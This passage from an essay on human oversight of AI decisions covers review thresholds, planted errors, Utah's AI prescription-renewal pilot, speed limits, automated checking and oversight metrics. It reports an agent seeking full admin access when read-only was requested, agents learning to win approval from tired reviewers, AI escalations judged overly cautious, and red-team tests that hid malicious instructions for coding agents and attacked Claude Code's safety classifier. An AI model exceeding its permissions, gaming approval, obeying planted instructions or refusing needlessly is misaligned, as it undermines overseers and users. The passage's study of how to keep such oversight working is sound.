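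Sampling doesn't prevent individual errors. If the department audits 5 percent of rulings after they go out, 95 percent of the wrong ones go uncorrected.

### Escalation by risk or uncertainty

Reviewers correct more errors if they see the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. The cost condition for review gives a threshold for each output. With p now the estimated chance that this particular output is wrong, a person should check it if

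p > c/(d × H)

where c is, as before, the cost of the check, d the chance of correcting an error and H the harm it would do. For the boiler instructions, this threshold was 0.8 percent. If a mistake could cause a gas leak and $20,000 of damage, it falls to 0.08 percent. A company with too few reviewers for everything above the threshold can rank the outputs by p × H and start at the top.

The hard part is estimating p, the probability that a decision is wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. It sends reviewers the 1,000 decisions in which it reports low confidence, and these include 70 of the errors. Perfect reviewers would correct 70 percent of the errors by reading 10 percent of the output. The other 30 errors are among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reads. Extending review to decisions with somewhat higher confidence may not catch them, because a system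 that has misread a rule can report as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one.

Reviewers wouldn't see these confident errors, so the deployer also needs to check a random sample of the decisions that the system didn't escalate. With 30 errors in 9,000 decisions, a sample of 300 would contain one error on average but have a 37 percent chance of containing none.

Fixed rules don't depend on the system's confidence. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, returns control to the user when the automated classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. But such rules cover only situations that somebody anticipated.

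### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners find out at once whether they spotted it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

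Planting known threats among the items people check measures their catch rate directly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted threats. Finding a gun in a picture is a clearer task than judging a computer command, but the figure shows that people can keep finding rare targets when their training and feedback are designed for it.

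Scores on planted images may also overstate screeners' skill, because a screener who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged that about a third looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found such flaws in 65 percent of the images with threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those with threats added to bags.

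Planted cases can also improve attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. In another experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Becker and colleagues think planted cases work mainly by making targets seem more common.

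Nevada could test its referees by inserting false citations into some drafts and withdrawing those drafts before they took effect. Referees might get better at spotting false citations but no better at noticing that the tool had missed part of the file, so the department would have to plant both kinds of error. It would also need to plant a fair number of them. A referee who catches 88 of 100 planted errors has a true catch rate between about 80 and 93 percent, but ten errors would be too few to measure one person's rate well.

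### Staged release in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. It can renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. The system asks patients about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

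1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The doctors therefore move from being in the loop to auditing a sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10 percent sample, which conflicts with the agreement. It also reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the published results don't yet show what happens when the AI acts alone.

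In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the 28 percent of cases in which it did not recommend renewal. Doctors judged 31 percent of these escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

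The 91 percent agreement rate is more informative than the 97 percent because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they could have agreed with a wrong decision. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a fair standard for borderline cases, but it doesn't address missing information.

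The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on the pilot's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that after about three months the state knew of no serious safety incidents, but that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. Even 250 patients without serious harm would only put the rate of serious harm below 1.2 percent. If one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm, there would still be a 78 percent chance of no cases among the first 250. The original list had 192 drugs, so the first phase covers little more than one patient per drug on average.

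*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the initial review and automatic escalation as meaningful safeguards. In April, however, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the worry about the first phase but not the later ones. The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a doctor handling a routine request may discover that the patient is getting worse. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

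By design, doctors review less of the AI's work after the first phase. How much patients lose depends on how many errors the continuous review was catching, and the published rates of agreement between doctors and the AI don't show that. Planting errors during the first phase would have helped show how often doctors caught them. The agreement's benchmarks include rates to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but no figure that the system must reach before doctors review less.

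A staged release also fails if the system changes after it has passed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its escalations too cautious. The tuned system would need a new first phase, at least for the kinds of case it used to escalate. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University warned more generally of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

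### Speed limits

When an AI system acts faster than people can respond, its deployer can limit how much it does before someone has time to check. If an agent can delete 1,000 records a minute and its supervisor needs 20 minutes to notice and stop it, a mistake can destroy 20,000 records. A limit of ten deletions a minute would reduce that to 200.

Stock exchanges use a more drastic version. After the 1987 crash, American markets introduced trading halts, known as circuit breakers. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day. Falls in the index triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed after each one.

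A halt gives people time to think, but they may use it badly. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then dropped the scheme. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. A limit also has to be based on the right measure. A halt triggered by a fall in the whole market would not have stopped Knight Capital, because its faulty orders didn't make the index crash.

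Delays and reversible actions are an easier way to give people time to catch mistakes, as long as somebody uses that time to check. For example, a company can keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days. Utah's 90-day cap on each prescription renewal similarly limits how long a wrong approval lasts, although it can't undo doses the patient has already taken.

### Automated checking

Some machine checks settle a precisely stated question. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds, no matter how quickly an AI produced the proof or whether any person could follow it. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they show only that a program gives the right result on the inputs tested.

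Neither a proof nor a database lookup can show whether somebody checked for the right thing. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and asks for proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, since an empty list is never out of order. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. Similarly, a database can confirm that a statute cited in a Nevada ruling exists, but not that it applies to the claimant.

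AI reviewers can consider less clear-cut questions, such as whether a command goes beyond what the user wanted, but they can share the blind spots of the system they check. If an AI makes errors in 1 percent of its outputs and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of them, errors remain in 0.1 percent of outputs. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the reviewer catches 90 percent of only the other half, and errors remain in 0.55 percent of outputs. A second copy of the reviewer could at best remove another 0.05 percentage points. A reviewer built differently, or a person who knows the subject, might remove much more.

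Outside testing can find some of these gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier in Claude Code with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't, combined.

A perfect test score can be weak evidence that a safeguard works. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. It ran 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models working with the classifier. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent, but it assumes independent tests, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4 percent. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09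 percent of the time without the classifier, so this test shows very little about what the classifier adds.

### What is left for people

Even if machines check individual outputs, people still have to decide what counts as an error and what the system may never do. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier caught the mismatch. A company could also write a rule that no agent may ever grant such a role, which would cover every later request without anyone having to read each one.

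People can also approve plans, which Claude Code users reject far more often than single commands. This works only if a person or an automated system checks that the agent follows the plan. Auditors can examine a sample of finished work, including work that the automated checker passed. Somebody also has to decide whether to deploy the system and when to withdraw it.

One rule covers thousands of outputs, so a bad rule can do thousands of times as much damage as one bad approval. Setting rules and auditing results also employ few people. A department that audits 300 rulings a month, at half an hour each, needs about one full-time referee to do the audits.

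### Supporting the person who checks

Where people do still review an agent's work, Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They group their proposals under six headings:

| Proposal | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval | Approval by reflex |
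| Decision design | Letting the agent act within set limits and show related changes together | Too many prompts |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planting known errors, or tracking whether review times fall | Decline that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI | Lost skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks and rotation between tasks | Fatigue |
| Role design | Choosing reviewers who don't gain from approval | Weak motive to object |

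The proposals draw on research about automation, but few have been properly tested with AI agents. One of them, having reviewers record their own view first, already looks doubtful in some settings because it did not help physicians notice a failing AI system. Some proposals also conflict. Adding a question to each of a hundred prompts would tire reviewers faster, so a deployer should cut the number of prompts before making the remaining ones harder to click through.

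Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a reviewer whose manager wants more time spent on each review can leave the file open without reading it.

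They also describe a risk that arises when developers train agents by treating a user's approval as a sign of good work. Tired reviewers who approve anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent then gets better at winning approval, which makes the next review weaker. Developers can reduce this risk by auditing a sample of approvals before training on them.

Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits seem the best place to start, because they don't depend on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped. Keeping reviewers' pay and targets separate from how much they approve has the same advantage.

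### Reviewing the whole system

Even an attentive reviewer can't see some faults. A referee who handles five appeals a day won't notice that the tool rejects claimants from rural areas slightly more often than others with similar cases, but an institution that collects every referee's results can detect the pattern. Ben Green also proposes requiring agencies to show that both the system and its human oversight work before they use the system.

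Utah has some of the necessary powers. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its AI approved and refused, and how often doctors agreed. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. After the licensing board complained, the state set up a working group with it. The state's slides also mention an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug from the list.

Such a review depends on good information and independence. The first results came from the company's own doctors, and the licensing board joined the discussion after the system was in use. Institutions, like individual reviewers, can also run out of capacity. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the State of Utah was asking the board to help assess about 40 further proposals, and that in October the state announced outside evaluators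 and new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

### Measuring whether oversight is real

To tell whether its reviewers are really checking, a deployer needs measures beyond the approval rate. Several can help, although each has a weakness.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Low or falling | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
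| Override accuracy, the share of overrides that an independent expert judges correct | Many overrides make the result worse | A reviewer who makes one correct override a year scores 100 percent |
| False override rate | Reviewers often change correct outputs | Experts may disagree about borderline cases |
| Time per case | Too short to read the file, or no longer for hard cases than for easy ones | An open file doesn't prove that anyone is reading it |
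| Requests for more information | None, even when the stakes are high | Reviewers can ask for show |

A deployer that knows the system's error rate can also work out the best that its reviewers could be doing. They can't have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so

catch rate ≤ share of outputs changed / AI error rate

If one draft ruling in ten is wrong and Nevada's referees change 2 percent of drafts, they catch at most 20 percent of the errors. The error rate has to come from an independent audit. If the department estimated it from the referees' corrections, any error they missed would count as a correct ruling, and they would appear to catch every error.
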